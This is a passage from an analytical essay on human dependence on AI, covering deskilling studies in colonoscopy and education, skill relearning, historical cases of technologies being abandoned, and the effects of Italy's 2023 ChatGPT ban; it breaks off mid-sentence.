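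The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. Before the AI system arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among patients they examined without AI. The confidence interval for this six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics could examine more patients who had symptoms or other reasons to attend. These examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the computer scientist Venet Osmani suggests that heavier workloads may have made doctors tired or hurried. This is possible, but the count excludes the suspended screening examinations, so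 the doctors' total workload may have risen much less.

A change in the patients is at least as plausible an explanation as deskilling. The clinics were taking more people from their waiting lists, and the records lacked a reason for 37% of examinations. Detection with AI was 25.3% in the same months, also below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be chance. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen both with and without AI. Deskilling could also produce this pattern, but only if the AI did not make up for the lost skill.

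Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the marker on the screen and looked less carefully without it. If so, they performed worse without forgetting anything, and might have recovered soon after the AI was permanently removed. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall, so the decline in detection was mainly in less dangerous growths.

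In the Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through a period without AI, a period with it and another without it. They found no significant change in unaided detection between the first period and the last.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom 6 were experienced |
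| Examinations without AI | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| Timing of the second measurement | While doctors used AI on other days | After they had stopped using AI |
| Growths counted | Adenomas of any size | Polyps of at least 5 mm |
| Detection by experienced doctors | 28.4%, then 22.4% | 28.3%, then 27.2% |

The Norwegian result makes a lasting loss less likely but doesn't exclude one. Among experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors improved with AI, from 31.9% to 39.5%, and their rate was 36.3% after it was removed. But they had gained more than a year of practice by then, and three of the seven performed 25 examinations or fewer in the last period.

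Some doctors question whether a lower unaided rate is a problem. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study, call the change "skill reallocation", because a doctor who leaves AI to spot polyps can pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. They consider this unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. But the clinic still depends more on AI if its doctors are worse at spotting polyps without it, however well they use the freed attention.

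In their reply, the Polish researchers described their work as hypothesis-generating. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, cites only the Polish study as evidence of a loss of unaided skill. It concludes that such evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

If the effect is real, it also makes the evidence that AI helps harder to interpret. Sánchez describes a trial with 685 patients in which AI raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. Budzyń and colleagues point out that doctors in such trials often examine some patients with AI and others without it. If using AI makes doctors less attentive when they work without it, the comparison exaggerates AI's benefit.

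### Beginners who learn with AI

Experienced doctors and pilots learned their skills before the automation arrived, but a beginner who uses AI from the first day may never do the work that builds the skill. Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students, who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a version that gave hints instead of answers, or no AI. Those with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than those with no AI, but scored 17% lower in an exam taken without it. Those given hints did far better on the practice problems than those with no AI, and about as well in the exam.

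Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar loss among 52 programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code). Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Liu and colleagues (2026) found that people who had used AI did worse without it and gave up sooner.

By contrast, Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that AI helped students learn. They gave 211 undergraduates at an American college 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use AI, and all then took a test without it. Students who had been allowed AI scored an average of 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. On a surprise test a week later, the gap was 3.9 points.

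Neither gap is certain. Students in the AI group were more likely to admit breaking the rules during the first test, and leaving out everyone who admitted it roughly halves the effect. Nobody broke the rules in the second test, but a gap as large as 3.9 points would arise by chance about 7% of the time even if AI made no difference. The AI group also did better on the essays that students wrote without AI in the second session, again with a wide margin of error.

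The results may differ from those of the other trials partly because these students could not use AI to finish early and learn less. They had a fixed amount of time, and those with AI spent less of it writing and more reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary-school students in which AI mostly harmed those who finished their homework fastest. Those who used AI but spent as much time on homework as other students got equally good exam results. Fixed time can't be the full explanation, though, because Bastani's students also practised in scheduled lessons.

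The type of task probably matters more. People learn to solve equations mainly by solving them, so a chatbot that supplies the solution removes that practice. Someone learning about gene editing needs to understand an explanation, and a chatbot can provide as many as the student wants. The undergraduates also knew they would be tested and could win money for correct answers, so they had good reason to learn as well as write an essay.

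Their chat records support this explanation. Among those who used AI, 61% used it only as a tutor or helper, while 9%, or about seven students, used it only to do the work for them. That last group's essays scored far higher than those of students without AI in the first session, but slightly lower a week later, when everyone wrote unaided. Students chose how to use AI, so the less interested ones may have been more likely to delegate. But other researchers have randomly assigned how people use AI. In four of the six such experiments that Contractor and Reyes found, steering learners away from delegation raised their later scores.

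Across 14 other studies that Contractor and Reyes compared, AI improved learning by an average of 0.19 standard deviations, a modest gain that would move a student from the middle of a class to just above it. This wider evidence doesn't suggest that AI generally prevents learning. However, many of the studies used AI that teachers or researchers had adapted for teaching, so the average is a weaker guide to what happens when a school simply allows chatbots.

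People who lose access to AI at work can lose most of the benefit it gave them. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to solve a business problem and write to their boss about it. AI raised the scores of less-educated participants by 1.24 standard deviations. On follow-up questions without AI, they scored only 0.17 standard deviations higher than similar people who had never had it. The two tests measured different things, but if the scores are roughly comparable, about six-sevenths of the advantage depended on continued access.

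These participants did no worse at the follow-up than if they had never used AI, so they had become dependent on it without losing any skill. An employer used to the better reports would still notice the drop in quality if the AI disappeared. Dependence can therefore increase because people become worse without a technology or because they become better with it, and only the first calls for retraining.

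None of these trials followed a beginner through a whole apprenticeship. A student who learns less algebra in one term can catch up in the next, but a junior lawyer who has AI write every first draft for five years may never learn to write one. Contractor and Reyes mention an experiment in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not junior ones. Perhaps the seniors already knew enough to learn from its drafts.

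### How quickly people relearn

People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. Psychologists call the difference "savings" and measure it as a share of the original learning time:

Savings = (original time − relearning time) ÷ original time

If a course took 20 hours the first time and takes 5 hours as a refresher, relearning takes 75% less time. Someone who never took the course would need the full 20 hours. An occupation whose workers' skills have faded could therefore recover much sooner than one whose workers never had them, even if both groups did equally badly in a test on the day the machine disappeared.

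The time saved in relearning depends on the skill. In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus, who tested his own memory with lists of meaningless syllables, took only about a fifth less time to relearn the lists after a month than he had taken to learn them. Fleishman and Parker (1962) trained people to keep a moving target centred with hand and foot controls, a task similar to flying. After breaks of up to two years, the trainees had lost very little of the skill, and they recovered most of that loss within minutes.

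Many jobs combine cognitive and physical skills. Winfred Arthur and colleagues (1998) pooled 53 earlier publications and found that skills decline further the longer people go without practice, and that cognitive tasks suffer more than physical ones. American flying rules allow for a similar difference. According to Casner and colleagues, a pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone by sight, but only six months before losing the right to fly on instruments. The greater loss of cognitive skills makes dependence on AI harder to reverse, because AI mostly takes over cognitive work.

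On the other hand, savings are a reason to doubt the slow recovery in Park and colleagues' model, which treats someone who has lost a skill exactly like someone who never had it. The studies of AI can't show whether recovery is slow, because none of them measured how long people took to regain their former level. The Norwegian trial comes closest, but it found no loss to recover from.

### The US Navy and celestial navigation

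An institution can stop teaching a skill while many of its members still have it. The US Naval Academy dropped its full course in celestial navigation in the late 1990s, when satellite positioning had become cheap and reliable. In this centuries-old method, a navigator uses a sextant to measure the angle between the horizon and the sun or a star, notes the exact time and works out the ship's position from printed tables.

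The Academy brought back brief lessons in 2015. Officers worried that an enemy could jam the satellite signals or attack the computers that used them, which would leave ships without a backup. The Navy had resumed training some of its navigators a few years earlier.

The Navy had lost much of its teaching, but restoring the lessons was fairly easy because it could borrow what it lacked from people who had kept the method in use. The US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for commercial ships, had never stopped teaching it. Government astronomers still published the tables every year, manufacturers still made sextants, and some officers who had taken the old course were still serving.

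The Navy still intended to rely on satellite navigation. Under a clear sky, a good navigator can use the stars to fix a ship's position to within a mile or two, while a satellite receiver is accurate to a few metres in any weather. A sextant is accurate enough for crossing an ocean but not for guiding a missile. Because the Navy wanted only a backup, a few hours of teaching were enough to reduce the damage that a loss of satellites would do.

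Suppose that a country needs 10,000 people with some skill, that 100 still have it, and that each can train two others a year, who can then teach in turn. The number triples every year and passes 10,000 in the fifth year. Starting with only 10 experts adds just two years. But if none are left to teach, the country must work from manuals, and experts often leave out of manuals what they consider obvious. It may therefore be worth keeping even a handful of people in practice.

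### From individuals to a whole occupation

The phase-outs of CFCs and leaded petrol provide little evidence about lost skills because they required little retraining. If a clinic or an office stopped using AI, people would have to take over the AI's work, and the time needed would depend on how many of them had done that work before.

That number falls as people retire. If careers last 40 years and newcomers stop learning a skill, a quarter of the workforce will never have learned it after 10 years, and three-quarters after 30. The Polish study could not have detected this loss, since all 19 doctors had trained without AI and the researchers followed them for about six months. Neither could the Norwegian trial, which ran for more than three years but followed the same few doctors throughout. No study found so far measures how well a whole occupation performs after giving up a technology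 that its newcomers trained with.

General-purpose AI could also affect many skills at once. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that losing mental arithmetic to calculators matters less than losing judgement, writing and critical reasoning to language models. Arithmetic is a narrow skill and calculators are reliable, while the abilities language models put at risk are connected and the models still make mistakes. This is plausible, but they don't measure such a broad decline. A machine's reliability also helps people only while they have the machine, so someone who can't add would still struggle without a calculator, however reliable it had been.

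Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that doctors practise colonoscopy without AI to preserve their skills, but this can lead to missed adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by about 8 percentage points. If that figure is right, a clinic that examined one patient in ten without AI would miss adenomas in about 8 more of every 1,000 patients than if it always used AI. Van de Sande and colleagues also suggest simulation, which would spare patients that risk but take up doctors' time.

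## The historical record of general technologies given up

Experiments on skills follow people for months or a few years, but a society may take generations to lose a technology or learn to live without it. The historical record covers much longer periods, and people who want to limit AI often cite it. The novelist Morrison (2025) argues that societies have given up many technologies, from electric taxis to Concorde.

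A full precedent for giving up electricity, computing or AI would meet five conditions:

- *Breadth.* Most of the economy used the technology.
- *Choice.* A government or community decided to give it up. It did not lose the technology in a disaster, and users did not simply drift to something cheaper.
- *Sacrifice.* Nothing better took over.
- *Rivals.* Competitors kept the technology and could have gained from it.
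- *Duration.* The society did without it for at least fifty years, by which time few people who had worked with it were still alive.

Most of Morrison's examples are of technologies that were not broadly used. London's first electric taxis appeared in 1897 and were gone within two years, because they were expensive, broke down often and were slower than horse-drawn cabs. The United Nations' 2005 declaration against human cloning did not call on anyone to give up something they relied on. Morrison also cites the engines of the Apollo moon rockets, which NASA no longer has the tooling to build. But NASA stopped flying them to save money, and engineers have since built more powerful rockets by other means. Collingridge never doubted that societies can refuse a technology early or drop one that works badly, and these examples are evidence only of that.

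### Wheels and steam engines

The Middle East was among the first regions to use carts and chariots. It later gave them up almost completely, though potters and irrigators kept using wheels. The historian Richard Bulliet noticed in 1967 that in years of reading classical Arabic he had never come across a mention of a wheeled vehicle. Bulliet (1973) argues in *Why They Lost The Wheel* that wheeled transport disappeared over roughly the first five centuries AD. A French traveller in the 1780s did not see a single cart anywhere in Syria.

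Pack camels replaced carts. Camels ate desert plants that cost nothing, nomads raised them, and a saddle needed far less wood than a wagon. The Roman emperor Diocletian's price edict, from about the year 300, capped charges at 20 denarii a mile for a wagon carrying 1,200 Roman pounds and 8 for a camel carrying 600. At those rates, two camels could move a wagonload for 16 denarii a mile, 20% less. Because these were legal maximums, they are only a rough guide to what people paid.

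Camels had probably been cheaper than carts for centuries before carts disappeared, so price alone could not explain the timing. In *Camels and Deserts*, Bulliet (2012) recalls giving a military explanation. Empires had kept the nomads out of settled country until better saddles and long lances made camel riders harder to exclude. Farmers could then rent a camel nearby, and the wagon makers gradually went out of business. Although camel breeders deliberately used their lower prices to drive out the carters, according to the encyclopedia article *Land Transportation*, nobody decided that the region should do without wheels.

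The exceptions support the cost explanation. Carts survived on the Caspian coast of Iran and in northern Turkey, where people could not breed camels, and in Central Asia, which had better wagon harnesses. Elsewhere the shift from carts to camels lasted more than a thousand years. Turkish migrants brought wagons back in the eleventh century, but camels were still cheaper, and wheels returned in large numbers only with European carriages and then motor vehicles. Trade did not collapse in the meantime. Camel caravans became the largest overland transport network before the railways, according to *Camel Caravans as a Mode of Production in Postclassical Afro-Eurasia*, an interview with Bulliet.

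Steam engines disappeared from most work much faster. They supplied about four-fifths of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900, and by 1930 electric motors supplied about as much. British Railways planned its withdrawal of steam and ran its last regular steam trains in 1968, but it had diesel and electric trains that were cheaper to run. Factories and railways came to rely more on machine power, and coal and nuclear plants still use steam to turn their generators.

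### Techniques that nobody chose to abandon

People in Greece stopped writing for about four hundred years. Between about 1450 and 1200 BC, palace clerks in Mycenaean Greece kept accounts of sheep, wool and oil in a script called Linear B. The palaces burned around 1200 BC. Archaeologists have found almost no writing in Greece from then until about 800 BC, when Greeks began to use an alphabet adapted from the Phoenicians.

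Each palace probably had dozens of clerks, who seem to have written little except accounts. When the palaces fell, nobody had stores to record or a reason to train new clerks. Within a lifetime, probably no one could read the tablets, and they remained unreadable until Michael Ventris deciphered the script in 1952. The clay tablets survived only because the fires baked them, so some Greeks may have kept writing on wood or skins that have since rotted. But the new alphabet has nothing in common with Linear B, which suggests that the Greeks had forgotten the older script.

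Roman Britain lost far more, because ordinary people there used the products of specialised trades every day. Farmers ate from wheel-made pots, and many lived under tiled roofs. *A Return to Prehistory?* (Ward-Perkins, 2005) describes how entire industries and commercial networks disappeared from the western empire in the fifth century and after. In Britain, potters stopped using the wheel for almost three centuries, and builders gave up brick and mortared stone.

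Potters went back to shaping pots by hand because their markets shrank, not because they thought hand-shaped pots were better. A specialist needs enough customers, and the number of customers depends on how far goods can travel. Suppose a workshop needs 3,000 customers to survive and sells to 18,000 people within 30 miles. If war and bad roads reduce its range to 10 miles, its market covers a ninth of the area and contains about 2,000 people. The workshop closes, although people nearby still want its pots. Its apprentices find other work, and after a generation nobody can teach the trade.

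Ward-Perkins argues that specialisation had also left people without the local skills to make good pots, because they had bought them from distant workshops for generations, and that Britain therefore fell below the level it had reached before the Romans came.

In an excerpt from his book *The Fall of Rome* (Oxford University Press, 2005), Ward-Perkins argues from archaeological evidence that living standards fell as Roman rule ended, while some historians describe a slow and mostly painless transformation. His case is strongest for Britain and weaker for the eastern Mediterranean, where cities and trade did well for much longer. He relies mainly on pottery, which lasts in the ground and which people at every level of society used. Pottery is a good guide to trade and craft skill but a weaker one to food or safety.

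### Japan's guns

The best-known story of a society choosing to give up a technology comes from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English. By 1575 Japanese armies had some of the best firearms in the world, but Perrin claimed that after 1637 the Japanese went back to the sword for more than two hundred years. Kirkus Reviews (1979) called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". The historian Watt (1979), in *a giant step back*, enjoyed the story but could not see how it proved Perrin's view that an economy can prosper without growing.

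Japanese historians reject the story that Japan gave up guns, because records show that peasants kept many of them. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) summarises their findings. A decree of 1588 told peasants to hand in all their weapons, but officials mostly enforced limits on carrying swords, which marked a warrior's rank. Peasants kept guns to shoot the boar and deer that ate their crops. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns and warriors had 200. In the villages of Shiiba in 1745, 955 households had 436 guns. After a great rebellion in 1637 and 1638, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor returned them in 1639.

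The Japanese largely stopped using guns against one another but kept them for farming. In 1610 the government threatened to kill everyone in any village that fought over land or water with bows, spears or guns. Villages registered their firearms and decided who could be trusted with one. Lords and peasants also had an informal understanding that neither would shoot at the other, so protesters usually fired guns only as signals.

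That is still impressive, but Japan was at peace and faced no threat of invasion. When order began to break down in the nineteenth century, people again acquired guns as weapons. Japan's strict modern gun laws originated separately, when American occupation forces disarmed the population after 1945.

Ming China's great ocean fleets are also a weaker example than their popularity suggests, because China ended a state programme but kept using ships. The court stopped the voyages after 1433 and for long periods banned private ones too, but merchants went on sailing illegally, and the court legalised much of the trade in 1567.

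### Nuclear power in Germany and voting machines

Germany chose to give up nuclear power, while neighbouring France kept it. Reactors supplied about 30% of German electricity around 2000. In 2002 the government passed a law to close them. A later government extended their lives in 2010, but reversed that decision months later, after the Fukushima accident in Japan. Eight of the 17 reactors closed in 2011 and the last three in April 2023.

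Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimate in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022) that the phase-out cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, or about €35 to €95 per German, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. They used hourly records from power plants to predict what each would have produced if Germany had kept open the reactors it closed after Fukushima. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The government also agreed in 2021 to pay four power companies about €2.4 billion in compensation.

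As supporters of the exit point out, wind and solar power have since grown by more than the lost nuclear output. But without the exit, the same wind farms and solar panels could have replaced more coal. Supporters also cite the risk of an accident and the burden of nuclear waste, but Jarvis and his co-authors conclude that these would have to be much larger than standard estimates to justify the cost of the exit.

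Germany accepted a moderate loss when it gave up nuclear power, because people still had electricity, and it completed the exit only three years ago. Italy closed its last reactors in 1990, after a referendum, and has operated none since. But nuclear power had supplied only about 5% of Italy's electricity, and in 2025 its government approved a bill to allow new reactors.

Some countries have also withdrawn computers from voting. By 2006 about 90% of Dutch voters used electronic machines. That October a campaign group showed on television that it could falsify results by replacing a machine's chips, which took only minutes. It also showed that radio signals from a machine could reveal how someone voted. The government withdrew its approval of the machines, and by 2008 the Dutch were voting with paper and red pencils again. In Germany, about two million people voted on electronic machines in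 2005. In 2009 the country's constitutional court ruled that voters must be able to check the essential steps of an election without specialist knowledge, which the machines did not allow.

This is renunciation on a small scale, since both countries accepted slower counts. It was easy because everyone could still use a pencil, officials knew how to count ballots by hand, and elections are rare enough for volunteers to do the work. A slow count also gives no advantage to a foreign rival. Dutch officials still used software to add up the totals from different places.

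### The Amish

The Old Order Amish, a religious community, come closer to renouncing general-purpose technologies than any country does. Around 1910, church leaders in Pennsylvania told members to take telephones out of their homes, and about ten years later they forbade connections to the electricity grid. They feared these links would weaken families and draw members into the outside world. The Amish have kept versions of these rules for a century while living beside neighbours who use both technologies, and they now number about 400,000.

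But few Amish homes had a telephone in 1910 and hardly any had electricity, so the leaders acted before their members depended on either. The Amish also still benefit from modern technology. They go to ordinary hospitals, hire drivers with cars, buy factory-made steel and sell their goods to people who use computers. They can live as they do because the surrounding economy uses the technologies they avoid. Their example is therefore weak evidence on whether a whole country could give up electricity, but it shows that people can hold to such a choice for generations if they have strong shared reasons.

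### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

The knowledge of how to make a technology usually outlasts its use, but MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that it can partly disappear. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down, from tacit knowledge, which they cannot, such as how to ride a bicycle. The physics of the bomb will survive in textbooks, but a designer's judgement is lost when the designer dies unless somebody has learned it in person. If all design and production stopped for about two generations, anyone who wanted a bomb would have to reinvent part of the craft.

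The sociologists Mackenzie and Spinardi draw much of their evidence in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* from countries that tried to copy a bomb. They recount that a Soviet spy, Klaus Fuchs, handed over a sketch and measurements of the American design in June 1945. Soviet physicists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also took longer, although some of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. Iraq bought furnaces, high-speed cameras and computer programs abroad, but still had no finished design in 1991, after some fifteen years of work. Mackenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear laboratories, and the designers insisted that computer models had not replaced human judgement.

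These delays had other causes too. The Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war, and Israel bombed Iraq's main reactor in 1981. The delays are therefore consistent with the argument, but they don't measure how much of the time went into recovering tacit skill.

In *Knowing Machines*, which reprints the study, MacKenzie sets out three objections that he and Spinardi accept. Everyone now knows that a bomb can work, so a new programme would not waste years doubting it. Engineers could also learn relevant skills from nuclear power stations or from work with conventional explosives. And a crude bomb might need much less skill than the sophisticated weapons that governments wanted. The weapons designer Theodore Taylor once argued that somebody who had enough plutonium could make one with kitchen mixing bowls and plastic explosive, though he later put his name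 to a more cautious assessment. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that losing the skill would not be enough, and that governments would also have to control plutonium and enriched uranium and stop wanting the weapons.

In any case, losing the skill would only delay redevelopment. If the Soviet Union took four years to copy the atomic bomb from scratch, a country with modern computers and old documents would probably not need much longer. The delay might still be useful, since MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that inspectors could detect the effort before it succeeded.

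There is some direct evidence that weapons skills fade. American workers stopped making a secret warhead material, code-named Fogbank, in 1989. When the government needed more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process and almost everyone who knew it had left. The first new batches failed. Engineers eventually found that the original material had contained an impurity its makers had not known was essential. They recovered the process within a decade, in 2008, with a large budget and a stock of the old material to study.

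South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them up. It dismantled six bombs around 1990, but few South Africans had known about them and no part of the economy relied on them. Nick Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, along with dismantling its institutions and changing what the weapons mean to people. His view fits the South African case, where the government decided it no longer needed the bombs while people still knew how to build them.

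### Slavery as an analogy

Some writers see the abolition of slavery as a precedent for giving up something an economy depends on. The historian Jean-François Mouhot, for example, has compared owning slaves with using fossil fuels. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, and an 1833 law began to free about 800,000 people in its colonies. The government paid their owners £20 million, about 40% of its annual spending, and paid the freed people nothing. Cuba and Brazil, which competed with British sugar planters, kept slavery for another fifty years.

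Historians disagree about how much Britain gave up. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that abolition came when the Caribbean plantations were already in decline. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that they were still profitable and growing when Britain banned the slave trade. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated that Britain's campaign against the trade cost about 1.8% of national income a year for sixty years. If Drescher is right, Britain chose to accept a substantial loss while its rivals did not.

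But slavery is an institution, not a technology. Abolition ended owners' legal power over other people but removed no tool or technique for growing sugar. Many freed people did similar work for wages, and planters brought in indentured workers from India. Giving up a tool or fuel also has no equivalent to the role of enslaved people, who gained from abolition and fought for it, most successfully in Haiti, where they overthrew slavery themselves.

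The abolition of slavery is good evidence that a society can defeat a rich and well-organised group that profits from the existing system, though Britain had to compensate its slave owners and the United States fought a civil war. It is evidence only about the political cause of entrenchment, not the technical one.

### How the cases score

| Case | Breadth | Choice | Sacrifice | Rivals | Duration |
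|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled transport, Middle East | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Steam engines, factories and railways | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Writing, Greece after 1200 BC | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Roman pottery and building, Britain | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guns as weapons, Japan | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| State ocean fleets, Ming China | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
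| Nuclear power, Germany | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Electronic voting, Netherlands | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Telephones and grid power, Amish | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons, South Africa | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Slavery, British colonies (not a technology) | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes |

No case in the table meets all five conditions. Some of the scores are debatable, but changing one or two of those would not produce a full precedent. Roman Britain fails only on choice, and the Amish fail only on breadth. Every society in the table that lost a broadly used technology either had a better replacement or did not choose the loss, and those that chose to make a sacrifice gave up something few people relied on.

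Surviving records could omit a real precedent. A people who gave up a useful weapon or ship might have lost their land to a rival who kept it, and the rival would have written the history. Most societies also left no written account of their reasons, so nobody can tell whether they gave up a technology by choice or lost it by accident. Archaeologists have found, for example, that people in Tasmania stopped making bone tools and eating fish several thousand years ago, but still disagree about whether the Tasmanians lost the skills or preferred to do other things.

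The historical record can also be exaggerated, because a society that gave up guns makes a better story than one that registered its hunting guns. Perrin's version is still widely repeated almost fifty years after he published it, although Japanese historians have argued against it since the 1980s.

The number of cases is also small. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey's longer list of general-purpose technologies has 24 entries, from the domestication of plants to the Internet, and no society is known to have renounced any of them across its whole economy. If each had a 12% chance of being renounced, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no renunciations (0.88²⁴). With only three technologies, a 63% chance of renouncing each would give the same 5% probability. This calculation overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats each technology as an independent trial, when several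 depend on one another.

Hardly any government has tried to give up a general-purpose technology, so the record is a poor guide to whether an attempt would succeed. Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, between 1975 and 1979, came closest. The regime emptied the cities, abolished money, closed the schools and shut down most modern medicine. Between 1.5 and 2 million of the country's roughly 8 million people died before Vietnam's army overthrew the regime. But it murdered many of them, starved or overworked many others, and kept its own guns and lorries, so no one can say how many would have died from the loss of technology alone.

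## What happened when deployed AI systems were withdrawn

Governments and companies have withdrawn AI systems from people who were using them, although most of them had not used AI for long. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The company counted about 100 million weekly users a year later and 800 million in October 2025.

Estimates of how many businesses use AI depend heavily on the question asked. In autumn 2025 about 10% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. The Bureau then began asking about use in any business function, and the share rose to about 18%. Surveys of individual workers give much higher numbers. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Microsoft survey in which three-quarters of knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information)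 used language models at work. Most American firms are very small, so a survey that counts every firm equally gives little weight to the large employers where many of these people work.

Like energy statistics, these figures record use, not dependence. Withdrawals are a more direct test.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, because it saw no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train a chatbot. OpenAI cut off Italian users the next day. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks and letting people object to the use of their data for training. Hardly anyone had expected the ban, and people in neighbouring countries kept their access, so researchers could use them as a comparison group.

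Within three weeks of Italy's ChatGPT ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that Italian developers' output had fallen by about 50% for two business days and then recovered. They compared more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, France and Austria. The 50% figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download. On an ordinary day, about 24 in every 1,000 developers who listed an employer or other organisation published a release, and the ban reduced this by about 12.

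The same developers' total activity on GitHub did not change significantly, and developers who listed no organisation showed no significant change on any measure. A team that postpones a release from Monday to Wednesday loses very little, so even a real 50% drop over two days would be weak evidence of dependence.

The paper that replaced this one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), did not find the same drop. It studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and covered four working days after the ban instead of two. It also used broader measures of output, such as whether a person had done any productive work on the site that day. On these measures the ban had no significant overall effect, except that Italians closed fewer "issues", the bugs and requests that a project keeps on a list.

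Less experienced users did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to do some work on each of the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that the chatbot had been giving beginners wrong answers that they could not spot, and cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect. They accept that it may simply have been a distraction. The result is about the ChatGPT of early 2023, which was much worse at programming than today's systems.

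Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) considered four days too short, so *Beyond Code* followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks. The study measured productivity as the total number of new projects, code changes and proposed changes. Users in Italy were 6.4% less productive during the four weeks of the ban. Productivity fell by 15.2% among the least experienced quarter and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned, while more experienced users had no significant drop.

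The two teams therefore disagree about beginners. Their measures may explain part of the disagreement, since one team mainly recorded whether people worked at all on a given day and the other how much they did. Beginners could have worked on more days and still finished less. The teams also drew the line between beginners and others in different places. The length of the studies does not explain the disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues' largest weekly drop for all users, 7.9%, came in the first week, the week that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied.

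Kreitmeir and Raschky also wrote that Italians could still use two rival chatbots, Claude and Google's Bard. Bonabi and colleagues reply that Bard reached the European Union only in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. They appear to be right about those two, but Italians could still use Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, and GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes code as programmers type.

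Some Italians also got round the ban. Within days, Google searches rose for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, and so did use of Tor, a network that hides users' addresses. Bonabi and colleagues checked for this by looking at the first week separately, assuming that few people would have started using a VPN so soon, but the search data make that assumption doubtful. Anyone who used a VPN kept access to ChatGPT, so the ban probably did less damage than a complete loss of access would have.

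Bonabi and colleagues also found that Italians reviewed and discussed other people's code about as much during the ban as before it. After ChatGPT returned, they did so 9.6% more than before the ban. Bonabi and colleagues count this rise as a benefit of access, but Italians also had access before the ban, so regaining it does not explain why they did more than they had before losing it.

Investors reacted to Italy's ban on ChatGPT as if it would seriously harm the companies most exposed to it. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) sorted Italian companies by how much of their work ChatGPT could do or assist with, and compared them with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, shares in the more exposed Italian companies did about 9% worse than shares in the less exposed ones. Smaller and younger companies suffered most. Financial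 analysts in Italy also published fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies.

The 9% cannot be the value of one month's work with ChatGPT. If a company is worth 15 times its annual profit, a month with no profit at all reduces its value by only about 0.6%:

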